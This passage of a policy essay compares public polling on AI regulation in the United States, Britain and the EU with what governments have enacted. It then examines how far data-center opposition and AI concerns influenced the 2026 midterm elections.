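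The most important state laws on frontier AI are California's, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed shortly before the June draft appeared in Congress. IAPP describes all three as transparency laws. They mainly require the largest developers to disclose how they handle serious risks and to report safety incidents. This is more than Congress has required but less than the pre-release testing that most voters support. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the current law a year later.

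Other governors have had to choose between their legislature and the industry. In May 2026, the same trade group asked Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

State governments do not always move toward more caution. In 2024 Colorado passed an act against algorithmic discrimination, and Trump singled it out for criticism in his December 2025 order. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department sued over the act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's Democrats may have decided the old act was too burdensome or wanted to avoid a long court fight.

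### Which officials are furthest from the public

| Officials | What they did | A related poll result |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Tried to block state AI laws before Congress had passed a federal one | 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI (AI Policy Institute) |
| The president | Made government review of frontier models voluntary | 71% support mandatory tests and 13% oppose them (AI Policy Institute) |
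| Congress as a whole | Passed no general AI safety law | 68% say the government has done too little (Annenberg) |
| The Senate | Removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 | 57% opposed and 19% supported a later attempt to block state laws (Institute for Family Studies) |
| Legislators in California, New York and Illinois | Required frontier developers to disclose risks and report incidents | 71% support mandatory tests (AI Policy Institute) |
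| Sponsors of a ban on superintelligence | Proposed a pause in advanced AI development | 21% prefer a temporary ban and 66% prefer guardrails (AI Policy Institute) |

The gap is widest between the public and the White House. Several poll results come from a group that campaigns for oversight, so the percentages may be too high, but Trump's positions would still be unpopular if support for testing were 15 points lower. He could also respond to the public more freely than Congress, since he could sign an order without a vote.

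The gap between what the public wants and what Congress has enacted is also wide. It is larger than the gap between the public and many individual members, who did not lean clearly toward either side in the NOTUS database.

State legislatures are closer to the public. Only about a fifth of Americans live in California, New York or Illinois, but those states' rules can affect how a company treats a model it releases everywhere. The dispute over preemption also divides Republicans. Most Republican governors opposed the moratorium, so they were closer to the public on it than their party's leader was.

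Some officials are more cautious than most voters, who prefer guardrails to a ban or a pause. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI's risks.

### Do officials only disagree about means?

A defender of Congress could reply, with some evidence, that its members want roughly what the public wants but have not agreed on how to get it. By mid-November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The act's critics in the safety movement opposed preemption, not federal rules. Blackburn introduced her own sweeping AI bill, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* (2026).

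Some members of Congress may want to act on AI but not know what to do. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying, "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Such an office is unlikely to produce a law soon, even if the member is as worried as the voters.

But if members of Congress disagreed only about means, they could pass the rules most of them accept, such as incident reporting, and argue about preemption later. Supporters of preemption have little reason to pass those rules first, because they would then have nothing to offer in exchange for preemption. Some of them believe safety rules work better when they are the same in every state. Others want a light burden on companies for its own sake, and they disagree with the public about how much regulation there should be.

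The reply is even less convincing for the White House. Trump did not have to reconcile rival bills when he signed the June order, and he chose voluntary access for 30 days. His administration's stated policy is a "minimally burdensome" standard. Trump and the public disagree about goals, even though he shares some of the public's worries about children and electricity bills.

### What the new majorities can do

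Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and some have promised very cautious policies. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI on the first day of the new Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. Others have narrower aims. Ted Lieu plans to push his bill on shutting AI systems down, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants federal scientists to lead a process for testing AI models.

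Democrats disagree about how to proceed. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out such a panel.

Democrats will have large majorities, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, but not large enough to pass laws alone. They would need four Senate Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take every Democrat plus 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. A pause on AI development is very unlikely to attract that many Republicans.

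Republicans are more likely to support measures on data centers. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting that would also protect electricity customers from costs related to data centers. That many votes would be enough to override a veto, though some senators may have supported the bill because of the permitting changes.

Democrats need no Republican votes to hold hearings, investigate companies or issue subpoenas. They can also add AI rules to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Supporters of preemption tried that approach in 2025 and failed. Trump could also change his position. Sanders told NPR that the president is a good politician who "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Trump might find it hardest to reject a bill that makes the accord's outside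 audits mandatory, since he has already signed a document that calls such audits critical to a safe future.

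## Is the gap found outside the United States?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between different ways of regulating AI. At least 2,000 people took part in each country. The survey firm Dynata recruited them through its online panels and used quotas and weights to match each country's population by age, gender and education.

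The study is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Someone who picks a national safety rule from the government over an international innovation rule from companies may have chosen it for any of those three features, but with more than 128,000 choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

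People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the choice could not show a preference between safety and innovation. The whole margin comes from the other 57%, where people chose safety by roughly 61% to 39%, a gap of about 21 points (12 divided by 0.57). The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

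This majority is much smaller than the 80% of Americans who chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's poll. But people in the experiment had to weigh three things at once, and the innovation option was a kind of regulation, so a cautious person could choose it. About 39% of respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions, though preferences were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

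| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (scale of 1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
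| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No significant preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg compare these preferences with the approaches of three major powers. They find that the European Union (EU) comes closest because it stresses safety, public authority and international cooperation. The American approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, fits least well. China's approach matches the public's preference for government authority but differs on the level of regulation and partly on its aim.

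That comparison mostly combines the preferences of all seven countries, so it can mislead about whether a government is at odds with its own people. Chinese respondents favored government authority and national rules and had no significant preference for safety, so China's approach suits them better than it suits the whole sample. They may also have been reluctant to tell a pollster that they disagreed with their government. The American mismatch remains when only Americans' preferences are considered, at least on safety and on who should make the rules. Germany was the only EU member country in the sample.

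The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, which have very different AI laws. Differences in public opinion are therefore unlikely to explain why the EU passed a broad AI law while Britain and the US Congress did not.

The study did not survey officials, but it compared elites, defined as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with other respondents. The elites favored safety less strongly. Many elected officials fit that description, so they might lean toward innovation even if nobody lobbied them. However, the elites also preferred government to technology firms more strongly than other respondents did. Social background could therefore help explain why officials put growth first, but not why they leave safety to the companies. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their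 main results.

### What the British public wants

*The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 87% of British adults would support a law requiring developers to prove that AI systems are safe before releasing them. Such a law comes close to the precautionary position because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the same poll, 60% would outlaw the development of AI that is smarter than humans, and 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

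YouGov conducted that poll of 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) also reports 71% support for licensing and 82% for mandatory tests by the government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. ControlAI has a direct interest in these results. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), ControlAI drafted a bill to ban superintelligence that an MP introduced in 2026.

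The 60% figure deserves more caution than the 87%, because British voters, like American ones, might prefer guardrails to a ban if pollsters offered both. However, ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% also supported an international treaty against smarter-than-human AI in an earlier poll in October 2023.

A survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute provides better evidence on regulation in general. NatCen, a social research organization, drew the sample from a panel it recruits at random, as it explains in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* In autumn 2024, 3,513 adults took part, 62% of those invited. Of the participants, 58% thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely.

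NatCen also says that 72% support laws on the use of AI. Greenberg's *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* reports the 72% from the same survey as the share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. A person could find a law reassuring without thinking its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so this is weaker support than NatCen's summary suggests.

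Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, compared the most left-wing third of the same panel with the most right-wing third. The right-wing group was more positive about most uses of AI, especially police facial recognition and welfare decisions, but support for regulation was equally high in both groups. In the United States, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want more regulation.

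Opinion on the pace of AI looks almost the same in Britain and the United States. *UK Compass*, a report on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults, found that 65% of Britons thought AI was developing "too fast", compared with 64% of Americans in AP-NORC's poll. Only 2% of the Britons thought it was too slow. In the same British survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines.

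The survey also included six trade-offs between safety and economic opportunity. On independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright and child safety, people chose the protective option by margins of between three to one and seven to one. They were almost evenly split on digital identity and on sharing patients' data with technology companies, despite the claim in the report's summary that they "pick safety every time". The difference on data sharing was only seven points. British caution therefore seems to weaken when people can see a benefit to a service they use, in this case the National Health Service.

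Although many Britons want the government to act on AI, 80% of respondents in the same survey distrusted its ability to control the technology. *UK AI Compass*, the project's website, reports that 78% wanted the AI Security Institute or a similar body to have real powers to make AI safe. The report includes advice on political messages, so its purpose was not only to measure opinion.

A poll by the Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster and regards public distrust as an obstacle, also found worry. MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025) reports that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity. The poll had 3,727 respondents, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* emphasizes that people see both risk and opportunity.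 The results do not show that people want strict laws, but they make it harder to dismiss British caution as a product of campaigners' questions.

### The law that Labour promised

Britain's government had promised to do much of what these polls favor. Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Parker's *Great (public) expectations* (2025). Labour won, and that July its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, included a line about such legislation. By March 2026, there was still no bill or consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026).

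Ministers had shifted their focus to economic growth instead. In January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told Perrigo that the government was sidelining its promises "for the shiny attraction of growth". A more sympathetic article, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), attributes the delay to "competing priorities". In December 2025, the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future, according to Hersey's *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (2025). The next day, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a new poll in which 89% wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

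Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI bill and an independent regulator. Its chair, Labour MP Alex Sobel, said no country's approach to AI was "fit for purpose", according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*.

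Sobel had also introduced the bill that ControlAI drafted. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can displace or get around human authorities. The bill would ban such systems and let the government restrict what developers need to build them. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Even if all of these lawmakers sat in the 650-member House of Commons, they would make up only about 11% of it. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get far without government support.

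Britain tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, which gets early access from companies under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But Perrigo reported that as of early 2025, the institute had no authority to make companies change a model or to stop its release. In August 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government might legislate if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. In October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

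Burnham's position changed at the end of November. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" because it might soon improve itself without human involvement. He will seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The agreement would require humans to stay in control of AI and developers to disclose risks, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass a cybersecurity bill for essential services, but he did not announce a law on frontier AI.

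His speeches were then close to what the public says it wants, but the law was not. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes commentators who attribute the change to a cyberattack on the government's welfare department and a letter from the AI Security Institute. Opinion polls do not seem to have caused it, since they had shown for at least two years that most Britons were cautious.

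### Do ministers and MPs know what voters think?

Only one survey of British MPs on AI appears to be public. YouGov questioned 108 MPs in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI, while 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points on the first figure.

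Only 6% of those MPs were confident that existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports almost no difference between Conservatives (7%) and Labour (6%). If MPs had doubts similar to the public's, the gap in 2023 may have been between the government and everyone else. The survey is now out of date, because voters elected a new House of Commons in 2024 and AI models have become far more capable. YouGov also did not ask MPs to estimate what their constituents wanted.

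*UK Compass* offers two reasons why ministers might underestimate public caution. Londoners were more enthusiastic and less worried about AI than people elsewhere, so a minister who mostly meets people in the capital would hear unrepresentative views. People who had voted Labour in 2024 and would do so again were also less anxious about AI than those who had left the party, so a Labour minister who listened mainly to loyal supporters could mistake their views for the country's. Neither finding shows that ministers actually underestimated public caution, and many people left Labour for reasons unrelated to AI.

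### The European Union's delay

The EU is a harder case because it passed the AI Act in 2024. The Act puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose among job applicants. Companies originally had to comply by August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed those deadlines to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

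European surveys give some idea of what the public wanted from the original law. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* describes interviews with 9,350 people in ten European countries and 4,000 in the United States in early 2023. In both Europe and the United States, more people "totally" agreed that AI needed careful management than about five years earlier. In an older UK government survey of several countries, 65% of Italians supported having a government-backed institute test powerful AI for safety, the highest share of any country surveyed. The German respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also strongly preferred safety to innovation.

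None of these surveys asked about the delay, and support for rules does not show whether people would oppose it. A German who wants strict regulation might accept another 16 months if she believed companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, but object if she thought the EU had given in to industry. To learn whether people oppose the delay, a pollster would have to explain both reasons and ask whether to keep the old deadline or extend it.

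The delay is also limited evidence about frontier AI, because it concerns particular uses of AI and the act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The amending law that introduced the delay tightened the rules in another area, by banning the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

It is also hard to say which officials voters should hold responsible. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, is not directly elected, but the amendment needed approval from the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and from ministers of national governments. Parker treats the EU and Britain as examples of the same move toward lighter regulation. Parker is right about the direction, but the EU still has a binding AI law, while Britain has no law specifically for AI.

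### A similar gap under different political rules

Britain also has a wide gap between the AI rules most people favor and the laws in force, even though its election campaigns are much cheaper than American ones. British law caps what parties and outside groups may spend, so there is no equivalent of a super PAC, and broadcasters cannot sell airtime for political advertisements. American-style campaign spending therefore cannot be necessary to produce such a gap, although a common explanation for permissive AI policy in the United States is that industry money dominates campaigns.

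Campaign spending may still have an effect in America, since two countries can have similar gaps for different reasons. The American gap is also larger. Trump tried to stop states from making their own rules, whereas British ministers postponed a bill and paid for testing. The American government's AI testing center has about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Campaign money might help explain why the American gap is larger.

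American companies and officials can also influence Britain without donating to a campaign. Most frontier models come from the United States, and Narayan has said that Britain depends on technology developed elsewhere. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. A British minister planning a strict law would have to consider whether American firms might withhold models or investment, or whether the American government might retaliate. In the *UK Compass* focus groups, a civil servant complained that people from frontier laboratories, and from think tanks those laboratories fund, dominated the government's advisory groups. That is one person's account, but if it is accurate, industry can shape policy in a way that spending limits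 would not prevent.

Legislative procedure is a weaker explanation for inaction in Britain, which has no filibuster or presidential veto. After the 2024 election, Labour held more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and by convention the House of Lords doesn't block bills that carry out a manifesto promise. Labour could have passed a frontier AI law, but the government chose other priorities. Procedure may still explain much of Congress's inaction.

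Concern about growth is a more plausible common cause, because politicians in London, Brussels and Washington have all worried that strict rules would drive away investment. This concern may not always be decisive, since EU officials faced the same competition from China and the United States and still passed a binding law, though they later gave companies more time to obey it.

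## Did voters act on their caution in 2026?

Officials can safely ignore a majority whose votes don't depend on the issue. Suppose a governor leads her opponent by 6 points and opposes mandatory testing of frontier models, which two-thirds of her state's voters favor. If 2% of voters switch to her opponent over testing and 1% switch to her, her lead shrinks by 2 points and she still wins. If 5% switch to her opponent and 1% switch to her, she loses by 2 points. Two-thirds of voters favor testing in both cases, but in the second, more voters choose a candidate based on it.

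Analysts disagree about how much AI weighed with voters in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump, according to The Free Press Journal. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, saw a referendum on Trump and his economy. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that he dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting".

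### What voters told the exit poll

In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their own community, and 23% said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress. Another 33% called them a "major" factor.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports that over half of voters called data centers a major factor. This does not confirm NBC's result, because both networks use the same survey. The Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* explains that the research firm SSRS conducts it for the AP, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and MS NOW. Matching figures from CNN and NBC therefore count as one finding.

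The survey is at least very large. SSRS aimed for about 75,000 interviews by phone and online in all 50 states, and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 of them. Some online respondents were volunteers, whom SSRS combined with people it drew at random from lists of registered voters.

The outlets differ on what the question asked about. Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters rated "data centers", and The Free Press Journal writes "AI and data centers". The Associated Press' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) mentions only "AI", which about a quarter of voters called crucial. The numbers are so close that the outlets are probably describing the same question. If so, a voter who answered "crucial" could have been thinking about superintelligence or about a data center's effect on her water supply.

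Voters were also pessimistic about AI itself. About 6 in 10 said in the exit poll that AI would do more to hurt society than help it, the AP reports. Similarly, 57% of adults called AI bad for society in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. About two-thirds in the same poll opposed building new data centers in the United States. Anyone who says two-thirds expect AI to harm society has probably confused these two questions.

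### The local ballot measures

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot contests on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers build. Accounts that describe the result as 40 restrictions passing are therefore slightly inaccurate. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of data centers and other projects.

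The measures differed in strength. They included outright bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use, and requirements for a public vote before construction. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures*, also lists limits on a facility's size and mandatory public hearings. Some measures were advisory, so a yes vote only urged local officials to act.

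These contests are good evidence of what people in those places want, because voters who ban a data center give up tax revenue and construction work for their town, a real trade-off that pollsters can only describe. Party seems to have mattered little. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democrats and Republicans did not differ much in the areas that voted for restrictions.

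But the places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Ohio alone held 21 of the 41 contests, and a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. The side favoring limits had also won all six local contests held earlier in the year, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Those wins could reflect either national support for limits or a tendency to hold votes where the subject is least popular.

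The results are also weak evidence of how much the issue matters to voters compared with others. Someone who would never change her vote for governor over a data center can still vote "yes" on a measure about one, because she doesn't have to weigh it against inflation or immigration, as she does when she chooses a candidate.

### How 56% and 1% can both be right

Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, also surveyed people after the election. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove their vote. That figure comes from his remarks at a Newsweek event, but other polls also gave AI a low rank:

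- In an NBC poll from October, 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine.
- A Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centers among Wisconsin voters, who nevertheless ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, The Free Press Journal reports, citing Wisconsin Public Radio.
- Likely voters opposed building AI data centers by 61% to 34% in a September poll by The New York Times and Siena University, but most gave priority to other issues, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

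The 56% in the exit poll and the 1% in Cygnal's poll come from different kinds of question. SSRS had voters rate each issue separately, and they could call any number of issues "crucial". Cygnal reported what drove each person's vote, so AI was competing with every other issue.

The table shows an invented electorate of 100 people who answer both kinds of question.

| Number of voters | Cost of living | Government corruption | AI and data centers | Their single top issue |
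|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major | Major | Crucial | AI and data centers |
| 22 | Crucial | Crucial | Crucial | Cost of living |
| 33 | Crucial | Major | Major | Cost of living |
| 34 | Major | Crucial | Minor | Corruption |
| 10 | Minor | Minor | Not a factor | Immigration |

Of these people, 56 rate AI and data centers as "crucial" (23) or "major" (33). Only one names AI when they have to choose a single issue. The other 22 who called it crucial said the same about the cost of living, and they chose that instead.

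The rest of the table also resembles the real electorate. Ninety of the 100 voters call the cost of living crucial or major, and 90 say the same of corruption. The exit poll found roughly nine in ten for each (CBS News, 2026). In the table, 56 voters call corruption crucial and 55 call the cost of living crucial. Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026), in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, report that more than half of voters called corruption crucial, slightly more than said so of the cost of living.

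A rating question makes almost any issue look important, because voters can call several issues crucial. The 56% for AI and data centers is middling compared with 90% for corruption. Asking voters to name a single issue has the opposite flaw, since an issue that every voter ranked second would score zero.

Poll results also depend on which answers voters can choose. The Romanian news site Gândul published early results for an NBC question on the most important issue in *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*. The economy got 39%, the state of democracy 32%, immigration 14%, health care 8%, foreign policy 4% and climate 3%. These add up to 100%, so NBC apparently did not offer AI as an answer, and AI's absence from the results is not evidence that voters didn't care about it.

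Neither kind of question measures what an official would most like to know, which is how many people would have voted differently if a candidate had taken another position on AI. If everyone in Cygnal's 1% had switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of AI, the Democratic margin would have grown by 2 points, enough to decide only close races. If a fifth of the exit poll's 23% had switched the same way, the margin would have grown by about 9 points. But a lifelong Democrat who called data centers crucial would probably have voted for a Democrat anyway.

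Christian Britschgi of Reason defends the idea of a "data center election" despite the 3% in NBC's October poll. He points out that nobody would have named data centers in 2024, and that voters who put the cost of living first may have been thinking of how data centers raise their electricity bills. The first point shows that the issue became more important to voters, though it started from zero. The second is plausible, but it would also mean that some of the anger about data centers was anger about prices.

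### Texas, Georgia and Ohio

Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states are centers of the construction boom. These victories are the best argument that the issue influenced votes for high office.

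In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers, but the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only", promised a proper moratorium and won. Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, also turned against data centers, and he lost the Senate race to Democrat James Talarico.

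Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks Abbott might have done better if he had taken a stronger position earlier, but said he lost by too much for that to have changed the result. Steinhauser's organization wants people to worry about AI, so his doubt about AI's effect on the race is more credible than a similar doubt from the industry would be.

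Inflation is a strong rival explanation. About 2 in 10 Texas voters said in the exit poll that rising prices had caused them severe hardship, and three-quarters of that group voted for Talarico. Another 6 in 10 reported moderate hardship, and most of them voted for him too. Candidates' positions on data centers seem to have mattered less than their party. Like Abbott, Democratic Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania grew more skeptical of data centers before the election, and he won by about 22 points.

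In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after campaigning partly on a moratorium. In November 2025, Georgia voters had already replaced two Republicans with Democrats on the commission that regulates the state's utilities, after Georgia Power's bills had risen six times in two years, according to the Associated Press' *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). One woman who voted for the Democrats said that affordable pricing was "the main thing". That concern would apply whatever had raised the bills, so her vote doesn't necessarily show caution about AI.

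Ohio's Senate campaign was more directly about data centers. Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Republican Jon Husted, whose opponents attacked him for voting for tax breaks for developers. Earlier in the year, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had called data centers an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". This suggests that campaign professionals took the issue seriously, but tax breaks for large companies can be unpopular whatever the companies build.

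The size of the Democratic victories is weak evidence of hidden anger about data centers. According to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), polls understated the Democratic margin by 8 to 9 points in the races for senator and governor in both Texas and Georgia. But they also understated it by about 4 points on average across 27 statewide races, so Democrats did better than expected in most of the country. Ohio held more local contests on data centers than any other state, yet its polling errors were only 2.0 points for the Senate and 3.5 for governor. If voters' feelings about data centers had caused the surprise, Ohio's errors would probably have been larger, unless its pollsters had already captured those feelings.

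A survey offers more direct evidence that the issue helped Democrats. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes the survey, in which researchers questioned 1,000 adults in August. Among those who opposed a data center in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits.

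This doesn't show that opposition to data centers changed anyone's vote. Trump promoted data centers prominently, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centers too. Controlling for party would not remove that effect, because two independents with the same ideology can feel very differently about Trump. CBS News reports that most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed having a data center nearby, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

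Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis that Reason cites. Britschgi suggests that the issue stopped helping Democrats once their Republican opponents had also turned against data centers. The Siena poll fits his explanation, since 42% of likely voters trusted Republicans more on data centers and 40% trusted Democrats more, a gap within the margin of error. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the subject.

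### Fear of AI or dislike of data centers?

Data centers are one of the few visible parts of the AI industry, and some people may oppose them because they fear the AI inside. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. CBS News found that voters' opinions of data centers were linked to their opinions of AI.

But most people give other reasons. In the August survey, where people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. In the Siena poll, 32% cited water or the environment and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI.

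The low figure for utility costs is surprising, because 77% of Americans had said in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll (Reuters, 2026) that they worried AI would make electricity more expensive. This resembles the difference between rating a concern and ranking it against others. Most people say they worry about higher bills when a pollster mentions them, but fewer name them unprompted as their reason for opposing a data center.

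In a September Fox News poll, 71% of voters opposed an AI data center in their area, but 52% favored building them in remote places (Balara, 2026, *Voters question whether AI's promise outweighs its risks*). At least 23% (71 + 52 − 100) therefore opposed a data center nearby but favored building them far away. Building a data center farther away doesn't reduce the risk that people lose control of an AI system, so these voters were probably not trying to slow AI down.

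Others want less construction everywhere. In a September poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, about 6 in 10 Americans supported limits on the number of new data centers, according to the Associated Press' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. A national limit could slow AI, because developers need data centers to train and run their models. But 53% in the same poll were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, so people might support even a national limit mainly for environmental reasons.

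### What the election can show about precaution

The local contests show that many communities were willing to accept an economic loss to avoid harms they expected from data centers, including some that had not yet occurred. A town that bans data centers before anyone has proposed one is taking precautions in the ordinary sense. But the precautionary position on AI concerns the technology as a whole. A local ban slows AI only if developers cannot build elsewhere, and analysts told Reuters that projects might move to other states.

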